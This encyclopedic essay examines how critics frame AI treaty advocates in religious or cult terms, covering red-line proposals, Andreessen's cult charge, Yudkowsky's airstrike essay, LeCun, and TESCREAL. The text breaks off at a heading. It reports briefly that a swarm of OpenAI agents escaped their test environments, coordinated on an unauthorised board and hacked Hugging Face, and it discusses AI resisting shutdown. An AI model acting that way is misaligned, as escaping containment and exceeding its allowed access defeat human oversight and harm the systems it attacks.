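# Religious and apocalyptic framing of AI governance advocates in the debate over treaties

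## What treaty advocates propose and what it means to call them religious

Since 2023, governments, companies and campaigners have argued over whether states should sign a binding agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many supporters fear that the technology could escape human control. Some opponents describe them in religious terms, calling them a cult, a doomsday movement, or servants of the Antichrist, who in Christian teaching is the deceiver opposing Christ before the end of the world. Critics who use this language include people on the secular left as well as investors and politicians on the right. Churches are also among those asking for limits, which complicates the charge.

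People tend to confuse three questions: whether the warnings about AI resemble religion, whether they are true, and whether the religious label changes what governments do. They often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. This is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it.

### What they want states to sign

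In this debate, an AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits, monitors or bans some kinds of AI development. The Council of Europe already has a binding convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, which commits its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it does not regulate the technology itself, so it does little for people who worry about what companies are building. Treaty advocates want more, and mostly propose agreed red lines, an inspection body or a halt to development.

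The best-known request for red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A red line is a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some of the organisers' examples concern how people use AI, such as giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut them off. The organisers endorse no particular list and leave that to scientists and diplomats, but they do describe how enforcement might work. States would agree on common rules by treaty, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations,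 and an international technical body would check compliance. The organisers asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

Readers raised good objections under the launch post for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on the forum LessWrong. The organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, and one reader pointed to its weak verification and to Soviet cheating. An organiser replied that they knew this history and that the call mentions enforcement because of it. Another reader asked where to draw the line on self-improvement. AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and having a human rubber-stamp the AI's decisions might satisfy the rule without slowing anything down. This second objection is harder to answer, and it matters more each year. In September 2026 the same two nonprofits joined a third group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement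 on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that builds better AI.

The usual model for the inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed a text published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). ("Frontier" models are the most advanced at any given time.) They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The request is cautiously worded, and neither the United States nor China signed the text.

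The most far-reaching proposal is a halt. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for one covering all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Other advocates would stop only superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with a demand for a treaty that would do this.

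Governments have so far signed only weaker commitments. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and the governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. There is no penalty for breaking these promises, and no international inspector checks whether they are kept. The next day, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's view that the text lacks teeth. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The red-lines deadline was then five weeks away, with no agreement in sight.

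### Who the advocates are

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* have no obvious shared creed. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Others include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Among the organisations that signed are Effective Altruism Sweden, Peace Movement Aotearoa and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

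The signatories also did not have to agree that AI might kill everyone. The text they signed lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control", but does not include the word "extinction". An organiser explained under the launch post that they left the word out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and because loss of control comes before most of the worst cases anyway. The organisers do worry about extinction and say so in the same discussion, which gives a suspicious reader some grounds for thinking they hid an apocalyptic belief behind milder words. But their explanation also implies that most of the coalition would not have signed a statement of that belief, so it is hard to attribute it to all of them.

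The reasons vary just as much among leading figures in AI. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Two company heads also spoke, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards and fast reporting of incidents, which falls well short of a treaty. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to one, proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

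Churches bring motives of their own. The Red Lines organisers list Pope Francis, who died in 2025, among the leaders who backed binding international guardrails. For a pope the word "religious" is a job description, so the insult works only on the secular advocates. (The same list includes US Vice President JD Vance, which sits oddly with his government's position. At the Security Council the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records.)

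The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters include the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist US senator Bernie Sanders. Some treaty advocates are also involved in the declaration, though it is not itself a treaty text. The newspaper notes that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

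### "Doomer" and effective altruism

Opponents call these advocates "doomers", a usually dismissive word for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer found the word in messaging from political committees funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump. The committees accuse doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI.

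Many of the people called "doomers" reject the label. It implies that catastrophe is inevitable, but they lobby for a treaty because they think the outcome is still open. The label also groups people who see a small chance of extinction with those who think it nearly certain, and it poorly describes advocates who worry mainly about bioweapons or children's safety.

Effective altruism comes up almost as often. It is a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and it is a large funder of AI safety work, meaning research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI disasters. According to the same newspaper report, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this cause over the past decade, and the most influential were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both have long had ties to effective altruism, and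 both invested early in Anthropic. So critics who speak of a church with rich patrons are right that rich donors fund the cause. But not all support depends on those donors, since someone like the prime minister of Norway doesn't need a grant to sign a statement.

### What a frame does

Researchers who study political language would call "cult" a frame. Under the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), someone who frames an issue emphasises certain features of it to favour one reading. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement or suggest a remedy. It need not do all four, and one sentence can do several.

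If someone writes, "The people lobbying for an AI treaty are a doomsday cult," the problem becomes the lobbyists rather than the AI systems. The sentence attributes their warnings to devotion and group pressure, so no one needs to look for a cause in a laboratory. It also implies that the followers are deluded and their leaders probably manipulative. It doesn't state a remedy, but most readers will supply one, because most people already have ideas about how to deal with a cult, and those ideas don't include negotiating a treaty on its advice.

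Advocates also frame the issue. The Red Lines organisers chose the phrase "losing meaningful human control" over "extinction" to emphasise the part of their worry that a head of state could endorse. They present uncontrolled AI as the problem, a race between companies as the cause, and a treaty as the remedy.

Entman illustrates the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When other subjects read the same option as "400 people will die", only 22 percent did. This finding should be applied to AI with caution. Entman warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Kahneman and Tversky also changed only the words,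 not the facts, whereas someone who says "cult" is also making a claim that may be true or false.

### Four claims inside one word

What exactly is the assertion? "Religious" can carry at least four, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that the warnings *resemble* end-times belief. Apocalyptic belief expects a final catastrophe that ends the present order, often with a new order to follow. A millenarian movement expects such a transformation soon and organises its life around it. Testing the resemblance means checking the warnings for a catastrophe, a short deadline, a saved few and a perfected world afterwards, and some of these features are there. In a comment on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must ensure "it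 is not the last". The remedy fits less well, since advocates propose to prevent the catastrophe through measures such as auditing, and people who believe that God has fixed the end do not usually try to prevent it. Secular political warnings also often follow this pattern. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", and few people would call him a prophet for warning about the climate. An advocate can accept much of the resemblance without accepting that the warnings are false.

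A more damaging claim is that advocates hold their view on faith. This is incompatible with President Trump's charge of a "hoax", because a hoaxer doesn't believe the story. One test of the claim is whether advocates make predictions that could fail, and whether they change their minds when one does. The Red Lines organisers do cite a forecast with dates: experts expected AI systems able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median guess of 2027. They can also point to July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel described this episode in detail, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The episode is decent evidence that AI systems can escape their restrictions, but much weaker evidence that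 they will wipe out humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger.

The charge of faith applies most strongly to one argument. Some advocates expect AI to improve so suddenly that little direct evidence will appear beforehand, and a commenter under the launch post concluded that "one should reason on priors", that is, on how likely something seemed before any evidence came in. An absence of warning signs could not count against such a belief. The belief can still be rational, since the priors may rest on an argument that outsiders can inspect. But that argument is then its only support, and critics are entitled to challenge it.

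To say that the movement *behaves like a cult* is to make a claim about its conduct, and a cult could still be right about AI. The relevant evidence would be testimony from former members, the treatment of dissenters, and the leaders' control over members' money, housing and friendships. Newspaper reporting on recruitment provides a little evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer visited an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for makers of online videos, who had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. One speaker said that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". That is perhaps manipulative in the way that advertising is. But the YouTube star Hank Green made a paid video with an AI safety group and still says he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo openly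 complains that many in the movement are too cosy with the companies. Cults do not usually tolerate such open disagreement. Closer study of particular groups might find worse conduct, but the findings would apply to those groups and not to the 20 states that asked for an inspection body.

The last claim is that the treaty itself *serves an evil spiritual end*, whatever its supporters intend. Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist are the prominent example. No measurement could settle the theological part of the claim, and Christians who dispute it argue from scripture and tradition. Evidence can help assess the political part, which is that an authority strong enough to police AI everywhere might be strong enough to tyrannise. One can read the powers in a proposed text, ask who controls the inspectors and whether a state can leave, and look at how existing inspectorates have behaved. The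 body that verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles and has not become a world government. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI is worth far more to its owners than nerve gas was, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses. Kratsios's objection to "global governance" includes some of the same political concerns without any theology. Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he expects it to come from unrestrained AI.

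## Marc Andreessen's 2023 charge that AI risk is a cult

In June 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that worry about AI risk had become a cult, and critics have reused parts of his argument since. He was reacting to three public warnings from that spring. Only one included a proposal for bombing, but that proposal shaped how he described the whole movement.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

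On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter to AI labs. The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, and wanted governments to step in if the labs would not stop. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. No leading lab paused, but the letter gave a protest movement its name. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May, and the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

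A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was far too little. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track all GPUs sold, with no exceptions for armies. He also wanted international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. In the passage that made the essay notorious, he wrote that if a government learned that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, it should fear a broken moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations" and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if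 that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Vice covered Yudkowsky's essay under a headline saying that he thought nuclear war preferable to advanced AI. The article's writer objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the war his own remedy would probably start. The headline is blunter than the essay, where Yudkowsky argues that states should accept a risk of nuclear war, not that they should choose one. But the headline is right that he considers extinction worse than nuclear war, because nobody would survive it.

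Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was describing law enforcement between states. They argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a government enforcing a publicly agreed rule, after warnings, differs from a person who decides alone to attack a laboratory. This is a good reply to anyone who reads the essay as a licence for private violence. Yudkowsky recommended none, and a lone attack could not achieve his goal because the other labs would carry on.

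The reply works less well for the treaty itself, because treaties bind only the states that join them and Yudkowsky's example was a country outside the agreement. That part of his proposal is preventive war rather than enforcement, and even some sympathetic readers complained that it went well beyond a treaty with strong enforcement. The nearest precedent is probably Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which the UN Security Council condemned unanimously.

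The third warning was much milder and contained no specific policy proposal. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### What Andreessen argued

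Andreessen answered a week later with a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

Andreessen writes that people have panicked over every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet. He grants that a panic can contain a legitimate concern, but thinks it inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He calls the claim that AI might kill everyone a category error, arguing that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is code that people own and control. He says it has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

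This is the only part of his argument against extinction risk that concerns how AI works, and it takes up two short paragraphs. It depends on the idea that only a living thing could act against its owners. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not alive, yet they pursued an objective in ways their makers did not intend.

Next he asks what would falsify the warnings and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, and he thinks the other side mostly answers them with "You can't prove it won't happen!" He finds the position so unscientific, and so close to a call for physical violence, that he will do something he says he normally would not and question people's motives. (The air strikes do a lot of work here. Without Yudkowsky's essay he would have had little excuse for the change of subject.)

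Andreessen offers three motives for the warnings about AI. Some AI scientists exaggerate the danger to advertise the importance of their own work. Others are "paid to be doomers". The rest belong to a cult. California has produced thousands of cults, he writes, most of them harmless and a few deadly, and "AI risk" is now one of them. He says it has drawn in wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom a jury convicted of fraud later that year. He also says the cult shows a full range of cult behaviours, but he doesn't describe any, such as how its leaders treat members or what happens to people who leave.

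Andreessen describes the beliefs of people who worry about AI by copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adding his own glosses in brackets. The first gloss fits well, since both millenarians and people who worry about AI expect a total transformation of society. The later glosses fit poorly. In the definition, dramatic events change the world, but Andreessen's examples are AI bans and air strikes, which are meant to prevent the change. He turns the purified world that follows the disaster into a world with "AI bans", which would be much like the world of 2023. He reduces the reward of the faithful to having other people admit that they were right, which most people with opinions would want.

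A writer for the Social Science Research Council makes a more careful comparison, dividing religious and secular apocalypse stories into shared stages. These include a prophetic warning, a tribulation that usually leaves only the worthy, and a climax at which humanity's survival is at stake. The people who signed the extinction statement warned of a threat to humanity's survival, but their warning included no worthy survivors, because an AI that wiped out humanity would kill the signatories too.

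The names on that statement are also awkward for Andreessen, since Hinton and Bengio made their careers in mainstream computer science, well outside any Bay Area subculture. He answers that the cult has "pulled in" some actual industry experts. But if every expert who comes to agree with the warnings counts as another recruit, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the cult theory, and he had just complained that the other side's hypothesis was unfalsifiable.

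Andreessen's best argument against a treaty, which doesn't depend on the cult charge, is that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, so suppressing it would take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". Yudkowsky's plan partly answers this objection, because inspectors would look for large clusters of expensive chips and could ignore people's laptops. But Yudkowsky also wanted the ceiling on computing power to keep falling as training methods became more efficient. If those methods improved enough, inspectors would have to monitor fairly ordinary machines. Even if Andreessen is a profiteer, treaty advocates still need to say how low the ceiling would go.

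### Baptists and bootleggers

Before calling AI risk a cult, Andreessen explains the politics of AI with a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, after working as a US regulator. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought selling alcohol on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it removed their legal competitors for one day a week. The bootleggers could hardly lobby for the ban in public, but they didn't need to, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Yandle thought that a rule with both kinds of supporter was especially likely to pass and to last.

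Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s. As Fortune (2023) summarised his telling on a podcast that his own firm sponsors, the Baptists sincerely blamed alcohol for America's moral decline, and the bootleggers were organised criminals who stood to make a fortune. His modern case is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", he writes, the big banks captured the process, and those banks are now much larger. He adds that this happens "even when the Baptists are right". That is a large concession. Yandle's model can help explain who gains from a rule, but it cannot tell anyone whether the danger is real. (Alcohol did kill people in 1920.)

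The model fits AI best where the rule is a licence. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman asked US senators to create an agency to license powerful models. A big company can afford the lawyers and audits, but a start-up or a group of volunteers who give their models away perhaps can't. Musk also somewhat resembles a bootlegger, since he signed a letter asking others to stop training better models while he was setting up his own AI company.

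A treaty that halted development fits the bootlegger analogy much less well. Bootleggers profited from bans because people kept drinking and needed a supplier. If inspectors could prevent companies from building superintelligence, no one would have any to smuggle. A freeze might protect the market leader for a while, but it would also take away the future product that the leader's investors are paying for. And not everyone at the top of these companies has since behaved like a bootlegger, who would not normally fund a campaign against the Baptists. Altman signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later put his own money into a political committee that attacks "doomers".

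Andreessen also stretches "bootlegger" to cover anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic". Yandle's bootleggers made their money from the rule itself, whereas a safety researcher draws a salary whether or not any government passes a law. The researcher does have an incentive to keep finding danger, which is a fair reason to check the research. Andreessen's claims deserve the same scrutiny, since he ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back the engineers building AI. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, pointed out that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and needed a new story after the crash.

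### Yann LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the charge more scientific weight. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun* reported that he had called fears of extinction "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult". But he also gave technical reasons, which are better than Andreessen's.

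LeCun compared AI to jet aircraft, arguing that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing. Engineers made airliners safe over decades, and he expects them to do the same for AI by building in objectives that a system cannot violate while it carries out a task. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of people had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. Yudkowsky's central argument is that trial and error would fail with superintelligence because people would not survive the errors. LeCun assumes that AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to learn from failures. If he is right, Yudkowsky's case is much weaker.

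LeCun also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said humans have that wish because evolution made them social and hierarchical, while orangutans are clever but have no interest in ruling anyone. Safety researchers usually answer that a machine might seek control without any wish to dominate, because it could pursue whatever goal it had better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.

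Asked why Hinton disagreed with him, LeCun said that Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did and was more optimistic about their path to human-level AI. This is an ordinary scientific dispute between two people who have known each other for decades, and it can be explained without calling AI risk a cult.

LeCun was harsher in posts quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, writing that prophecies of doom leave most people feeling helpless and that a small number of radicals, with money from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", had gained major influence over regulators. David Sacks later made the funding a theme of his own. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had met people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years, and others who had stopped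 because they expected AI to bring paradise. He called both groups "eschatological cults", meaning cults concerned with the end of the world.

Both men were responding to screenshots from PauseAI's chat server, where people described months of grief and trouble sleeping. The distress was evidently real, though a hostile user had chosen the messages, and another member in the same discussion reminded everyone that experts are often wrong. Such distress is a reason to speak carefully to frightened people, but it is not evidence against the warnings.

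LeCun has since turned similar language on the industry. According to The Decoder, he said of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence), and concluded that Amodei must be dishonest, corrupt or convinced of his own superiority. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence "took the pill" and were "hypnotized", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. By then he was describing much of Silicon Valley as deluded, including people who welcome superintelligence.

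### The manifesto of October 2023

Andreessen himself arguably belongs to Chollet's second group, the people who expect paradise. His June essay opens with a promise of "good news" and says that AI may save the world. In October he went further with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of statements that begin "We believe", including a belief in accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as possible with few restraints. He had described AI in June as a program like any other, but in the manifesto he calls it "our Philosopher's Stone", and he ends with a list of "patron saints". A critic at the Genetic Literacy Project called the text more a religious catechism than a manifesto, and noted that it treats anyone who slows AI down as essentially a murderer, on the grounds that AI will save lives.

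Showing that Andreessen also sounds religious doesn't refute his June essay, just as showing that Hinton sounds religious wouldn't refute Hinton. But Andreessen's manifesto shows how little the resemblance proves, because it too has a promised transformation, a band of believers and a moral enemy. If those features were enough to make a cult, his own movement would count as one. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose acronym TESCREAL covers both camps, would gladly accept that conclusion.

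Governments took up AI risk that year despite Andreessen's cult charge. Two weeks after the manifesto, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Andreessen's allies later gained more influence. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, became a White House adviser on AI, and in April 2026 Krishnan blamed "doomers" for an attempted murder.

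### The charge that doom talk leads to violence

Andreessen had warned that some cults end in killing, and he named the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. Critics found their first example in November 2025, when OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Sam Kirchner, aged 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI, a group that blockades and protests at AI companies. According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in a dispute during which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April. Stop AI says it had removed him.

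On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. At OpenAI's headquarters, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had kerosene and a lighter with him. Prosecutors say he carried a document in which he planned to kill Altman, wrote of humanity's "impending extinction" and listed other AI executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

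Krishnan wrote that the doomers should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". Fortune's editors put "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in the headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, gave Goldman the full argument. She accepts that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has never advocated violence, but argues that leaders who keep insisting that extinction is imminent will reach young, anxious people in search of a purpose, and that some of them will conclude on their own that violence is justified.

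If the allegations are true, this case fits her account fairly well. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama had written on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Some people in AI safety accept part of the point. Agustín Covarrubias works at Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He rejected blame for the attack but said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

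The case fits Andreessen's account much less well. In the cults he named, leaders directed or encouraged the killing, whereas these groups had little contact with the suspect and discouraged him. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages in about two years and had no role in the organisation. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone answered with a firm yes. Both groups condemned the attack.

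Other violence against technology has had little to do with fears of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a local data centre. Gibson found a note there reading "No data centers". Many residents oppose data centres because of power bills and noise. The German Vulkangruppe, whose members say they are defending nature, has carried out at least 13 attacks on infrastructure since 2011, according to the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters ransacked an AI lab in September 2026 and left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers".

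Some broader evidence links fear with violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. But the association doesn't show whether fear produces the support or whether angry people are more prone to both. The study also concerns technology in general, and few people who express support for violence ever commit any.

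PauseAI's leaders argue that their movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people are more dangerous when they are on their own and have no lawful way to act. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, offered some support for this when he told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. The theory is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups and still allegedly carried out an attack.

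Executives as well as safety campaigners frighten the public about AI. Altman and others have said that it could cause mass destruction or mass unemployment, as several people reminded Krishnan. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that talk of AI as disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. Treaty campaigners at least tell them that governments could still stop it.

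## Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on the ideologies behind AI

Andreessen attacked people who wanted to restrain AI companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres want those companies restrained, but like him, they use religious language about people who fear extinction. They also count Andreessen among the believers. In their view, the people who promise that AI will save humanity and those who warn that it will end humanity belong to one movement, and both draw attention away from the harm that AI already does.

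Gebru studies bias in algorithms and says she lost her job at Google for raising concerns about language models. Torres spent about ten years in the movement that the two now criticise. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how often utopian movements had turned violent. This account concerns the movement's ideas and attitudes and does not describe cult-like control. Torres has received death threats and harassment, which Brennan condemns in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a long reply to the theory. Brennan says that no thinker in these movements supports such behaviour.

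### The seven ideologies

Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL to a wide audience in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres and Gebru's academic paper followed in *First Monday* in April 2024. They wanted to explain why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task, and traced the ambition to seven overlapping ideologies. The summaries here draw on Globaia's guide to the paper.

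| Ideology | Central belief | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend their biology | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a rupture in human history | The word dates from 1991, Ray Kurzweil's bestseller from 2005 |
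| Cosmism | Our digital descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can by evidence and calculation | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Oxford, late 2010s |

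Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as versions of it. Rationalism and its offshoots are more loosely connected. Rationalists wanted to think better, partly because building a utopia would take many clever people. Effective altruists applied the same habits to morality, and longtermists then reasoned that most of the people anyone could help have not been born yet. The movements also share members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, joined the Extropians in the 1990s, helped found longtermism and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres says the acronym began as a way to avoid explaining these connections whenever the paper mentioned someone like Bostrom.

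### Eugenics and the limits of ancestry

The paper's most serious historical claim concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. The early eugenicists followed Francis Galton in encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. From the 1990s, their successors hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Huxley connects the two waves because he promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Modern transhumanists reply that they want people to choose their own enhancements, without state compulsion. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice.

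The paper also cites more recent evidence. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and has since apologised for it. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people that, according to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, took points away from anyone with an IQ of 100.

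This reflects badly on the people involved, but it is not evidence about whether an AI could escape its owners. Researchers still use regression, a statistical method that Galton also devised. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that they are explaining why companies are racing to build AGI. The history of an idea can help explain that, though Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits. The history explains much less about treaty advocates, who want the companies to stop.

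One of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on the ideologies' ancestry. Engineers normally test a product for a stated purpose. If a company offers a system that can supposedly do anything, nobody can draw up the right tests, because nobody knows what it is for. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in July 2026 are an equally good example for Gebru and Torres and for the people they call doomers.

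### One faith with two forecasts

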